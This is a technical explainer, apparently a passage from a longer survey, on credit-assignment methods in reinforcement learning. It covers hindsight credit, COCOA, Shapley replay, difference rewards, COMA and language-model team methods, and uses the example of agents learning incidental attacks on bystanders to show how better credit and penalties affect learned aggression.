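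In the bystander example, the luck might be the opponent's strength. Suppose half the opponents are weak, and the agent beats 90% of the weak ones and 30% of the strong ones, so it wins 60% overall. With the ordinary baseline, an attack followed by a win over a weak opponent receives a credit of 0.4. With a baseline that accounts for the opponent's strength, it receives 0.1. The average squared credit falls from 0.24 to 0.15, and would fall further if the baseline accounted for more of the luck.

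The later information must be independent of the action, given the situation in which the agent acted. Suppose attacking lowers the chance of winning from 60% to 50%, and the baseline uses a detail that reveals the attack, such as the bystander lying on the floor. The baseline is then 50% after an attack and 60% after refraining. The average result of each action equals its baseline, so the agent never learns that attacking lowers its chance of winning. Mesnard and colleagues compare this to learned helplessness, because the agent attributes every outcome to chance.

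To prevent such leaks, they train one network to summarise the whole episode in a way that predicts the return, and another to predict the agent's action from that summary. They penalise the first network whenever its summary helps the second. They prove that if the summary is independent of the action, the average update is correct and the estimated advantage is no noisier than with an ordinary baseline.

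The independence requirement also limits what the method can correct. In the plans example, the quality of the agent's later moves would explain most of the wins. But that quality correlates with attacking, so the summary has to leave it out, and the attack still gets misleading credit.

The main experiment was a game with three rooms. The agent could pick up a key in the first room, collect ten apples in the second, and open a door in the third if it had the key. Opening the door gave a reward of 1, and picking up the key gave none. In the harder version, the apples in each episode were randomly worth either 1 or 10 each, which made the door's reward hard to notice. The new method learned quickly and consistently to open the door, while a standard actor-critic agent needed about 3 billion steps to open it 80% of the time. When every apple was worth 1, the new method and the actor-critic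 agent both solved the task, but the two versions of hindsight credit did poorly.

In another test, each episode mixed several small tasks whose rewards came much later. The new method solved all of them in under 500 million steps, while the actor-critic agent had still not learned the tasks with small rewards after 2 billion steps. The independence requirement also mattered in practice. When the researchers weakened the penalty for leaks in a simpler problem, performance fell sharply.

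### Crediting rewards instead of states

Later states often contain traces of what the agent did, which is a problem for hindsight credit too. If the bystander is still on the floor when the agent wins, that state could only have followed an attack, so the version that conditions on states sets h to 100% and credits the attack with helping to reach that state. The attack did help to reach it, but that has nothing to do with winning. In *Would I have gotten that reward?* (2023), Meulemans, Schug and colleagues prove that when every sequence of actions leads to a different state, this version is identical to REINFORCE without a baseline.

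Their own method, Counterfactual Contribution Analysis or COCOA, looks back from the reward. Its *contribution coefficient* measures how much more likely an action makes the reward than the policy's usual mix of actions does:

coefficient = P(reward | action) / P(reward) − 1 = h / π − 1

Here h is the probability that the agent took the action, given that it later received this reward. Suppose the agent attacks 40% of the time. If attacks also make up 40% of its choices before wins, the coefficient is zero, whether or not the bystander is on the floor. If they make up 60% of its choices before wins, the coefficient is 0.5 for attacking and −1/3 for refraining. After every win, COCOA multiplies these coefficients by the reward and updates both actions, including the one the agent did not take. With a 60% win rate, the products average 0.3 and −0.2, which are the two actions' advantages.

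Meulemans and colleagues tested COCOA on a one-dimensional version of the key-and-door game, with 100 steps between the key and the door and apples of varying value along the way. They ran each method 30 times. When they supplied exact coefficients, COCOA solved the task almost immediately, as fast as a learner that knew the true value of every action, while both versions of hindsight credit did barely better than REINFORCE. When COCOA had to learn the coefficients, it still needed the fewest episodes. As the distance between key and door grew, the other methods collected less of the treasure behind the door, but COCOA's results stayed fairly stable.

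The state version failed because the state recorded whether the agent was carrying the key, so it credited picking up the key for every apple. The return version failed because it is biased in many environments. Its formula assumes that any return could have followed any action. If attacking made winning impossible, every attack would have a return of zero and so would get zero credit instead of blame. The credit for refraining would still make attacks rarer.

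COCOA can also confuse rewards of equal size if it identifies outcomes by the size of the reward. That version did noticeably worse when the researchers gave the treasure the same value as some of the apples, while a version that learned features of the rewarding object kept working. An agent that earns 1 point for stealing an apple and 1 for winning a contest would need the version that learns features. Otherwise, attacks that bring in apples could get credit for wins.

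### Replaying the game

A developer with a simulator can test what would have happened if the agent had acted differently. Li and colleagues propose replacing some of an episode's actions with new choices from a reference policy, running the environment again and subtracting the new return from the original one. The replay reuses the recorded results, including their random outcomes, as long as its states and actions match the original. Once it reaches a different state, it draws new random outcomes.

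The *Shapley value*, a formula from game theory for dividing a joint payoff, turns these differences into credit. Suppose the agent attacked, made a good move and won. If replacing the good move would have lost the contest and replacing the attack would have changed nothing, the good move gets all the credit. If the win required both, each gets half. The Shapley value can therefore separate an incidental attack from the good moves that accompany it, which frequencies alone cannot do.

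However, the separation works only if the replay returns to the original states. If the attack leaves the bystander on the floor, a replay without the attack never matches the original, so the program also redraws the later moves and the luck. An incidental attack before a win then gets a credit of 0 or 1, depending on the result of the new contest. For an agent whose later moves don't depend on the attack, the credit still averages zero over wins and losses, but it is noisier than with an ordinary baseline.

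Li and colleagues trained agents on a 100-step version of their skill-and-luck test, with 50 runs at each noise level. Without noise, several older methods did as well as the new one or better. When every reward included noise with a standard deviation of 3, the new method beat all ten alternatives, including hindsight credit, Mesnard and colleagues' method and COCOA. It used twice as many steps per episode but needed at most a quarter as many episodes. On a harder task that required up to 25 correct choices in a row, with 16 replays per episode, it needed fewer episodes but did not reduce total simulation.

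The credit also depends on the reference policy. In a 13-step task with a key and a locked door, every step got about the same credit when the reference acted at random. When the reference could already walk to the goal, the steps after the door got almost none. An attack that helps would get no credit if the reference policy always attacks.

Some replays are easier with language-model agents, because the transcript may contain everything that affects what happens next. *The Trace Is the State* (2026) uses this in C3, a method for teams of such agents. C3 goes back to a recorded point in the conversation, substitutes a different message and runs the team forward from there. It needs no learned model of the alternatives, and its estimates are unbiased as long as the transcript is the complete state. An attack that deleted somebody's files would break this condition unless the program also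 restored them.

Because C3 redraws chance events in every run, an accurate estimate can take many runs. In a contest with a 60% win rate, eight runs with an attack and eight without would give an estimated difference in win rate with a typical error of 0.24. Reducing the error to 0.05 would take about 190 runs of each. *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems through Orchestration Traces* (2026) notes that the computation required also increases with the length of the transcript and the number of messages.

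*Counterfactual Credit Policy Optimization for Multi-Agent Collaboration* (2026) describes CCPO, a comparison that needs less computation. When one agent advises another that solves the task, CCPO also runs the solver without the advice and credits the adviser with the difference in reward. Because CCPO credits the agent rather than individual turns, it can't distinguish an attack from the adviser's other actions.

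### Letting a model supply the alternative

Many environments cannot be replayed. A *world model*, or learned simulator, can stand in for them, but it has to predict the luck as well as the effect of the action. In *Look Back*, Kim, Abbasov and colleagues (2026) instead train a *counterfactual world model*, which takes a recorded step and a different action and predicts what would have followed under the same luck. In the bystander example, it would start from the contest the agent actually played and predict what, if anything, would have changed if the agent had left the bystander alone. The learner uses the predicted returns as baselines.

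Kim and colleagues build such models in two ways. If a simulator can repeat the same luck, they train on pairs of outcomes that differ only in the action. Otherwise, they take an ordinary world model that turns random noise into predictions, find the noise that would have produced the observed outcome, and run it again with that noise and a different action. They prove that when luck changes the next state much more than the action does, the counterfactual model can be more accurate than any ordinary one trained on the same amount of data. In experiments under such conditions, it was easier to learn and produced better policies. But if the model wrongly predicted that the agent would have lost without attacking, the attack would still get credit for the win, and the agent would learn to attack.

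*Counterfactual Quotient Models* (2026) goes further and models only what the agent's first action changes, assuming the agent follows its usual policy afterwards. Future events the action makes more likely get positive values, and those it makes less likely get negative ones. For an incidental attack, "bystander on the floor" would have a positive value and "contest won" would have a value of zero.

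*Beyond Temporal Proximity* (Corcoll, Wei and Gilligan-Lee, 2026) uses a language model's general knowledge instead. Claude Sonnet 4.5 reads a finished episode, identifies the earlier events that best explain each reward, and gives each event a weight. A program then moves the reward to those events without changing the total. In Crafter, a survival game where the researchers gave all the rewards at the end, this method beat another that also used a language model. Its lead grew as episodes got longer, and at 1,000 steps it scored about twice as much as the other method. PPO alone did little better than random play.

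These results show that a language model's explanations can be useful for learning, but nobody replays the episode to check them. Suppose a win comes three steps after an attack and the discount is 0.9, so the win is worth 0.73 at the time of the attack. If the model wrongly attributes half the win to the attack, the agent receives that half immediately, and the win is worth 0.86. If the agent doesn't attack, the win is still worth 0.73. The agent would learn to prefer attacking because of a plausible but mistaken explanation.

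*Hindsight Credit Assignment for Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Tan, Yang and colleagues, 2026) introduces HCAPO, a method that uses the agent's own language model to assign credit. After a successful attempt, the program adds the outcome to the prompt and measures the probability the model now assigns to each action the agent took. Actions that score well relative to the rest of the attempt get extra credit on top of the equal credit GRPO gives them. With a 7-billion-parameter model, success rose from 77.6% to 91.4% on simulated household tasks and from 66.1% to 73.8% on an online shopping task. The scoring took only 8.3% of the training time.

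Those gains are large, but they don't show that HCAPO identifies causes. GiGPO, which compares actions taken in the same recurring situation, reached 90.8% and 72.8% without using hindsight probabilities. As Zhang points out, a model given the outcome still may not be able to tell whether it came from luck. *TreeHCA* (2026) notes that for tasks with only success or failure, exact hindsight ratios correctly rank the actions available in one situation, but HCAPO's ratios are not exact. According to *GraphHCA* (2026), the main practical difficulty is estimating the hindsight probabilities.

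HCAPO's shortcut could be especially bad for incidental attacks that are already habits. The correct ratio divides the attack's probability in hindsight by its probability beforehand, but HCAPO divides by the average hindsight score of all the actions in the attempt. If the model attacks 90% of the time whatever happens, the correct ratio is 0.9/0.9 = 1, and the attack should get no extra credit. If the average score in the attempt is 0.6, HCAPO computes 0.9/0.6 = 1.5 and strengthens the habit. HCAPO also discards negative hindsight credit in successful attempts, so even an attack scored as irrelevant keeps its equal share of the credit. Tan and colleagues found that agents took fewer redundant steps, and attempts on the shopping task shrank to about 5.8 steps, compared with 7.8 under GRPO. But they identified redundant actions by the same hindsight scores, and a shorter attempt can still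 contain a habitual attack.

### Choosing between the methods

The table compares how much credit each method gives to an attack that happens to precede a win. The agent attacks 40% of the time and wins 60% of its contests whether or not it attacks.

| Method | Source of the alternative | Credit for the attack | Extra cost | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary baseline | Average return | 0.4 | Very little | Needs many episodes for luck to cancel |
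| Return-based hindsight credit, COCOA | Frequencies in past episodes | 0 if the probabilities are exact | A network that guesses actions | Poor or outdated estimates, shared causes |
| Counterfactual baseline | Later information about luck | 0.1 after a weak opponent, 0.7 after a strong one | Networks for the summary and the guesser | Information that reveals the action |
| Shapley credit | Replay in the environment | 0 if the states match, otherwise 0 or 1 | At least twice the steps | Needs a simulator that can restart anywhere |
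| C3 | New runs from the transcript | 0.4 on average, with added noise | Many runs per message | Effects that the transcript leaves out |
| Counterfactual world model | A model edits the episode | 0 if the model is right | Training the model | Errors about what attacks do |
| Explanatory world model | A language model's explanation | Whatever share the model chooses | Reading each episode | Plausible but false explanations |
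| HCAPO | The agent's own rescoring | GRPO's equal share, possibly more | 8.3% of training time | Extra credit for habits |

Replay is the safest choice for a short game with a good simulator because it doesn't rely on a learned model of what attacks do. Where replay is impossible, COCOA suits a game with a few clearly distinct rewards and enough wins to learn from. A counterfactual baseline is more useful when a large, observable chance event decides most contests. For a language-model agent in the real world, the methods that need little compute also have the weakest evidence that they measure causes. A developer could check a method's credits by rerunning a small random sample of episodes with and without the attack.

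### What zero credit leaves in place

Even perfect credit assignment will not teach an agent to stop making attacks that don't affect the outcome. *Towards Practical Credit Assignment for Deep Reinforcement Learning* explains that hindsight credit does not update actions that have no effect. An agent that attacks 40% of bystanders at the start of training will therefore still attack 40% at the end, and one that learned to attack 90% by copying aggressive players will stay at 90%. Removing the noise from credit assignment only prevents luck from making the agent more or less aggressive.

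A small penalty per attack would reduce the habit, but only slowly. Suppose each attack carries a penalty of 0.05, a win gives a reward of 1, and a REINFORCE agent with a softmax policy and a learning rate of 0.1 initially attacks 40% of the time. On average, its attack rate falls to 5% after about 4,600 episodes. Reaching 1% takes about 21,000, because the agent learns about the penalty only by comparing attacking with refraining, and attacks become rare.

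Accurate credit makes such a penalty work more reliably. With an ordinary baseline, luck in the contest typically moves θ, the parameter that controls attacking, about 20 times as far in one episode as the penalty does on average. The penalty's steady effect takes about 400 episodes to catch up with the accumulated noise. If the credit for winning is exactly zero, the contest adds no noise and only the penalty moves θ.

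When attacks help the agent win, as they probably did in the apple games, accurate credit makes the agent more likely to attack. A developer can use that credit to see that the aggression comes from the game's incentives, but can remove the aggression only by changing the rewards, the rules or the permitted actions.

### Penalising attacks directly

The simplest change is to subtract a fixed penalty from the reward for each attack, whether or not it helped. Any penalty makes refraining from incidental attacks the better choice. If an attack raises the chance of winning by 50 percentage points, the penalty deters it only if it exceeds 0.5, half the value of a win. The agent would then stop attacking and win 40% of its contests instead of 90%.

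A penalty reduces only the attacks that the developer can detect. Suppose an agent shoots 30% of bystanders, shoves 10% and leaves the rest alone. None of this affects whether it wins, and the developer penalizes only shooting. If shooting disappears and the other two actions keep their relative frequencies, shoving rises from 10% to 14%, but total aggression falls from 40% to 14%. If shoving helped the agent win as much as shooting did, however, the agent would switch to shoving everyone. If the detector also counts harmless acts, the agent may learn not to block a rival's path or defend itself.

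Another danger is that the agent may have learned to play well only in plans that include an attack. Suppose those plans win 80% of the time and its peaceful plans win 20%. If the penalty for attacking is below 0.6, the agent keeps attacking. If the penalty is larger, the agent becomes peaceful and plays badly, unless it discovers that it can make the same good moves without attacking. The developer could help by adding examples of skilled, peaceful play before applying the penalty.

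GRPO can also change how strong a penalty is, because it divides by the spread of rewards in each group. Suppose two of eight attempts include an attack, each attack carries a penalty of 0.05, and all eight attempts win. The penalty is the only difference between their rewards, and each attack gets an advantage of −1.73. A penalty of 0.5 would give the same advantage. If only four of the eight attempts win, the spread is about 0.5, and a penalty of 0.05 lowers an attack's advantage by only about 0.1. The same penalty therefore has little effect while the agent often loses and a much larger effect once it nearly always wins.

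A penalty may also stop working. In the berry game that Köster and colleagues designed, some populations went back to attacking agents that had broken no rule, although they still lost points for each hit. A developer who penalises attacks would therefore need to keep measuring them after they seem to have disappeared.

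## How can one agent's aggression be separated from its team's win?

Agents on a team often receive the same reward, so each is rewarded partly for what its teammates did. Suppose a team of three earns a reward of 1 if at least two members hold a position. Two agents hold it while the third attacks a bystander. The team wins, all three receive 1, and a policy-gradient update raises the probability of the attack as well as the two useful actions.

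If the third agent only attacks or stands idle, this error cancels on average, as it does for a single agent, because its teammates win just as often either way. But the updates are noisy, and the noise grows with the size of the team. *COSAC* (Deshmukh, Subramanian and colleagues, 2026) explains that in a large team, the randomness of everyone else's actions obscures one agent's effect on the reward.

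Suppose each agent guards its own position half the time, and the score is the number of guarded positions. An agent's choice changes the score by 1. The choices of two teammates typically shift the score about 0.7 from its average, and those of 16 teammates shift it by 2. In the larger team, the agent needs about eight times as many episodes to detect its own contribution equally well. An ordinary baseline doesn't solve this, because it subtracts the average score but leaves in the effect of the teammates' choices in that episode.

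### Subtracting the score without one agent

The *difference reward* compares what happened with what the team would have scored if one agent had acted differently:

difference reward = team's score − team's score with this agent's action replaced by a default

Wolpert and Tumer developed this idea around 2000 for problems such as routing data through a network. In *Collective Intelligence, Data Routing and Braess' Paradox* (2011), they call it the "wonderful life utility", after the Frank Capra film in which a man sees the world without him.

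The default action here is standing idle. Replacing either holder's action with it leaves only one agent at the position, so the team loses and each holder's difference reward is 1 − 0 = 1. Replacing the attack leaves two holders, so the team still wins and the attacker's difference reward is 1 − 1 = 0.

An agent that raises its difference reward also raises the team's score. Write G(a) for the score when the agent takes action a and its teammates' actions stay fixed, and c for the default. If the agent switches from a to a′, its difference reward changes by

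[G(a′) − G(c)] − [G(a) − G(c)] = G(a′) − G(a)

When an agent changes its action, its difference reward changes by exactly as much as the team's score, because the subtracted term G(c) doesn't depend on what the agent did. A shared reward also changes with the score this way, but it is much noisier. In the guarding example, the difference reward is always 1 for guarding and 0 for not guarding, whatever the teammates do. In the team of three, an attack gets 0 whether the team wins or loses, so luck never makes attacking more common.

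The proof is harder to apply when teammates react to each other. If one agent holds the position only because it saw another do so, its action isn't fixed. Wolpert and Tumer therefore set everything the agent's action affects, including other agents' later actions, to a default. The altered record doesn't have to be a possible game, so nobody has to work out how the game would have continued. In practice, Wolpert and Tumer could only estimate the most important effects.

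### When every agent is redundant

Suppose all three agents hold the position. Replacing any one of them leaves two, which is still enough to win, so every difference reward is 0 even though the team won by holding. That is correct advice for a single agent. But difference rewards are not shares of the win, since they add up to 0 here and added up to 2 when two agents held the position.

The Shapley value, which the previous section used to divide a win among one agent's actions, can also divide it among agents. An agent's Shapley value is the average change in the score when it joins the game, if agents join one at a time in a random order and those who haven't joined yet stand idle. If all three agents hold, the second to join always turns a loss into a win. Each agent is second in two of the six possible orders, so each gets 1/3.

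| What the agents do | Shared rewards | Difference rewards | Shapley values |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two hold, one attacks | 1, 1, 1 | 1, 1, 0 | 1/2, 1/2, 0 |
| All three hold | 1, 1, 1 | 0, 0, 0 | 1/3, 1/3, 1/3 |

Shapley values always add up to the team's gain over everyone standing idle, and an agent that never changes the score gets nothing. They are fairer as shares, but they can mislead a learner. Suppose three agents get in each other's way, so that the team scores 0.9 with three holders and 1 with two. When all three hold, each has a Shapley value of 0.3. The third agent would get 0 for attacking a bystander instead, so it would learn to hold, which lowers the team's score from 1 to 0.9. Its difference reward would be −0.1 for holding and 0 for attacking, which accurately reflects its effect on the team's score but favours the attack. Exact Shapley values also require the score for every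 combination of agents, 8 for a team of three and 1,024 for a team of ten.

As a team improves, difference rewards give a spare agent less reason to help. If each of the other two agents holds the position with probability *q*, the third agent's help matters only when exactly one of them is there, which has probability 2*q*(1 − *q*). This is 50% when *q* is 0.5, 18% when it is 0.9 and 2% when it is 0.99. An agent that spends its time attacking bystanders therefore has almost no incentive to return to the position when its teammates are reliable. A shared reward has the same weakness because its average update is the same.

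### Choosing the default action

Difference rewards stay aligned with the team's score whatever the default action, as *Collectives for the Optimal Combination of Imperfect Objects* points out, but their values depend on the default. Suppose the default is holding instead of standing idle. When two agents hold and one attacks, all three now get 0. If one of the holders stood idle instead, it would get −1, so holding is still better than idling by 1, and the average update is the same as before. But someone who used the rewards to judge which agents had helped would now reach a different conclusion. If attacking were the default, every attack would get 0, however much it helped or hurt the team.

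Wolpert and Tumer note that the choice of default can affect how well the agents perform, but over a wide range of defaults, it doesn't affect whether difference rewards work better than a shared reward.

The *aristocrat utility* subtracts from the actual score the average score over all the actions the agent might have taken, weighted by its own policy, so there is no need to choose a single default. Suppose one of the two holders holds 90% of the time and idles otherwise. When the other holder is in place and the third agent attacks, the average score is 0.9, so the first holder gets 0.1 for holding and −0.9 for idling, while the attacker still gets 0.

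### COMA and its StarCraft teams

Computing a difference reward requires either a formula for the score or a simulator that can replay the game with one action changed. Foerster, Farquhar and colleagues (2017), in *Counterfactual Multi-Agent Policy Gradients*, wanted to train teams in StarCraft, a combat game that they could not rewind in this way. Their method, COMA, trains a *critic*, a network that estimates the value Q of the whole team's joint action. An agent's credit is

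credit = Q(joint action) − Σ π(b) × Q(joint action with b in place of this agent's action)

where π(b) is the probability that the agent's policy gives to action b. This is the aristocrat utility with estimated long-term value in place of the immediate score. Like any baseline that ignores the agent's own action, the subtracted average leaves the average update unchanged.

The critic receives the full state of the game, but only during training. The agents act on their own observations. To keep the calculation manageable, the critic takes the teammates' actions as input and outputs one value for each action open to a single agent. Five agents with ten actions each have 100,000 joint actions, but the critic needs only ten outputs at a time.

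Foerster and colleagues tested COMA in battles between equal teams of three to five units, with the game's built-in AI controlling the enemy. Each unit could see only as far as it could shoot. All units received the same reward, which was the damage they inflicted minus half the damage they took, plus 10 points for each kill. A win added 200 points plus the team's remaining health. The researchers trained each method 35 times. The table gives average win rates at the end of training.

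| Team | COMA | Same kind of critic, ordinary baseline | Better of two independent learners | Hand-written rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 marines | 87% | 83% | 56% | 35% |
| 5 marines | 81% | 71% | 63% | 66% |
| 5 wraiths | 82% | 76% | 57% | 70% |
| 2 dragoons and 3 zealots | 47% | 39% | 27% | 63% |

Comparing COMA with an ordinary baseline best isolates the value of counterfactual credit, which added between 4 and 10 percentage points. For three marines, the difference is within the margin of error. On the mixed team, COMA did worse than a simple rule under which units run into range and concentrate their fire on one enemy at a time.

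These battles provide little evidence about incidental aggression, because the agents' task was to attack and they were rewarded for damage. Better credit assignment made them fight better. The agents also shared one network, so in a game with bystanders, learning to attack enemies could make them more likely to attack bystanders too, even if credit were assigned accurately.

### When the team must learn the reward function

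A critic has to predict the rewards that follow a joint action, and its targets keep shifting as the agents learn. *Difference Rewards Policy Gradients* (Castellini, Devlin and colleagues, 2020) avoids the critic by working with immediate rewards. At each step, its method, Dr.Reinforce, takes the team's reward and subtracts the average reward the team would have received over the agent's possible actions. It then adds up these differences, discounted for delay, and uses the total in a REINFORCE update. If the reward function is unknown, a network learns to predict the reward from the state and the joint action.

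They tested both versions in two grid games, with ten runs per method. In one game, rovers had to spread out over a set of landmarks, and in the other, predators had to keep a randomly moving prey in sight. Agents with a known reward function learned good policies at every team size. Agents with a learned reward function did equally well in teams of three. In the rover game, they fell behind as teams grew but still beat COMA. In the predator game, they stayed close to the version with known rewards, while COMA, with five or eight agents, did worse than agents that each learned independently from the shared reward.

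The learned version performed poorly in the rover game, probably because it needs accurate predictions for actions that the agents rarely take. When Castellini and colleagues tested the reward network on random states and actions, its errors in the rover game grew with the size of the team. If one agent in the team of three had attacked a bystander in almost every episode, the network would have few examples of the team winning without an attack, and it might wrongly credit the attack with the win.

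Subtracting rewards step by step also misses delayed effects. Castellini and colleagues prove that their method's average update is the same as with a shared reward, but the proof treats later states as unaffected by the agent's earlier actions. Suppose an agent removes a rival at step 1, and the team scores at step 5 because the rival is gone. At step 5, the method replaces only the agent's action at that step. The rival is still gone and the team still scores, so the difference is zero and the attack gets no credit for a win it caused. COMA avoids this error in principle because its critic also estimates later rewards. Wolpert and Tumer's approach avoids it by also replacing whatever the attack changed.

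### Teams of language models

Agents in a language-model team usually write messages in turn, and each reads what earlier agents wrote. The simplest way to measure an agent's contribution is to leave it out. *Counterfactual Credit Policy Optimization for Multi-Agent Collaboration* (CCPO) does this with an agent that advises a solver. If the solver would have been right without the advice, the adviser gets 0 credit before any rescaling.

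The gains were modest and uneven. When both methods used GRPO, CCPO beat a shared reward by 1.0 to 2.2 percentage points with each of four models on MATH500, a set of mathematics problems. On the much smaller AMC23 test, CCPO ranged from 15 points better to 12.5 points worse. CCPO needed extra runs without the adviser, so the two methods did not use equal amounts of computation.

Leaving an agent out also changes what the others read. *The Trace Is the State*, which introduced the C3 method of swapping one message and rerunning the rest, shows that this biases the credit in a way that more runs cannot remove. Suppose a solver succeeds 60% of the time whether its adviser writes a polite message or a hostile one, but only 40% of the time with no message. Leaving out the adviser gives the hostile message an average credit of 0.2, because either message is better than none. Replacing the hostile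 message with another that the adviser might have written gives the correct average credit, 0. The bias is the same for every message the adviser could have sent at that point, so it doesn't change their ranking, but it would distort comparisons of credit between agents.

*The Trace Is the State* compares C3's ranking of alternative messages in a two-agent team with a reference based on 16 new runs per message. With four runs per message, C3's ranking had a correlation of 0.69 with the reference, while a critic trained on the same data reached 0.29. Teams trained with C3 solved 82.8% of MATH500 problems, compared with 74.5% for teams trained with a shared score and 69.3% for teams trained with a method that uses a critic.

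C3's credit was much less reliable in longer chains of agents. The researchers split the runs for each message into two halves and checked whether both halves ranked the messages in the same order. The correlation between the rankings was 0.64 for the first agent in a chain of two, but only 0.01 for the first agent in a chain of ten. That agent's message made so little difference to the final answer that almost all the variation in its credit was noise. The problem would be worst for an incidental attack, because its true effect is zero.

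*Who Deserves the Reward?* (2026) trains a planner that assigns subtasks to workers with access to tools. Its method, SHARP, is named after the Shapley value, but it removes one worker at a time and measures the change in the result. If any two of three workers could get the right answer, each would get a marginal credit of 0 instead of its Shapley value of 1/3. SHARP averaged 32.56 on four question-answering benchmarks, compared with 30.81 for the best method that used only a shared reward. The share of workers classed as harmful fell from 5.48% to 4.40%.

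SHARP would still reward an irrelevant attack when the team wins, because it adds each worker's marginal credit to a shared reward for a correct answer. Part of the planner's reward is the average of its workers' credits, with negative credits counted as zero, so this part would be no lower for assigning a harmful task than for assigning a useless one.

Deshmukh and colleagues' method, COSAC, needs no extra runs of the task. It fits a regression to a batch of episodes, assuming that each agent's action adds a fixed amount to the team's score. It then uses the agents' current policies to sample how later agents might have responded to a different action. If one agent tends to attack when its teammates hold the position, the regression can attribute the win to the holding because it includes all the agents' actions at once. This requires the batch to contain some episodes in which the two don't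 occur together.

The assumption of fixed contributions works poorly for a team that needs at least two holders, because holding would get the same credit whether it decided the game or was redundant. Deshmukh and colleagues show that adding terms for pairs of agents can capture some of these interactions. In a simulation with 16 agents, COSAC's credit had a mean squared error 30 times lower than that of a shared reward. With language models, COSAC reduced *training regret*, the reward lost during training compared with the best possible, by 61% on coding relative to a shared reward and by 17% on science questions relative to the best alternative without a critic.

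COSAC also counts an agent's influence on its teammates. If a hostile message made the next agent check its work more carefully, the message would correctly receive credit for the improvement, and the team would learn to be hostile.

### Harm that the score leaves out

The language-model teams earned rewards mainly for correct answers, so a hostile act that left the answer unchanged would usually not have lowered their reward. *The Trace Is the State* describes C3's credit as exact "for the terminal reward it is given", so the credit doesn't account for harm which that reward leaves out. Similarly, the attacker in the team of three has a difference reward of 0 because the score counts only the win, not the bystander's injury.

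Suppose the developer subtracts 0.3 from the team's score whenever a bystander gets hurt. When two agents hold the position and the third attacks, the score is 0.7, and a shared reward gives 0.7 to all three. The holders lose reward for an attack they didn't make, and the attacker still receives a positive reward. With difference rewards, each holder gets 0.7 − (−0.3) = 1 and the attacker gets 0.7 − 1 = −0.3, so the whole penalty falls on the attacker.

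Whether an agent's behaviour looks good or bad can depend on whom the score counts. In a traffic example from Wolpert and Tumer, six drivers travel between two towns, three on each of two routes, and each trip has a cost of 83. Then a link road opens between the routes. When the first driver switches to it, that driver's cost falls to 81, and the cost for the two drivers left on the original route falls to 82 each. But the switch adds traffic to part of the other route, which raises the cost for the three drivers there to 93 each. If the score counts all six drivers, the total cost rises by 26 and the switching driver's difference reward falls by 26. If it counts only the three who started on that driver's route, their total cost falls by 4 and the difference reward rises by 4. When all six drivers choose for themselves, the cost of each trip rises from 83 to 92.

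Scoring an agent on everyone's results doesn't always discourage attacks. In Perolat and colleagues' orchard game, the total harvest recovered once agents began removing each other, because the apples had time to grow back. A score that counted every agent's apples could therefore have rewarded some attacks.

Difference rewards can also miss harm that two agents cause together. Suppose two agents shoot the same bystander, either shot alone would cause the injury, and the score loses 0.3 for the injury. If one agent's shot is replaced, the other's shot still injures the bystander, so neither agent is penalized. If one agent shoots 90% of the time, the other's average penalty for shooting is only 0.03, and if both always shoot, neither has an incentive to stop. Shapley values would give each agent a penalty of 0.15. A simpler remedy is to subtract 0.3 for every shot at a bystander instead of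 every injury, so that each agent is penalized for its own shot whatever the other does.
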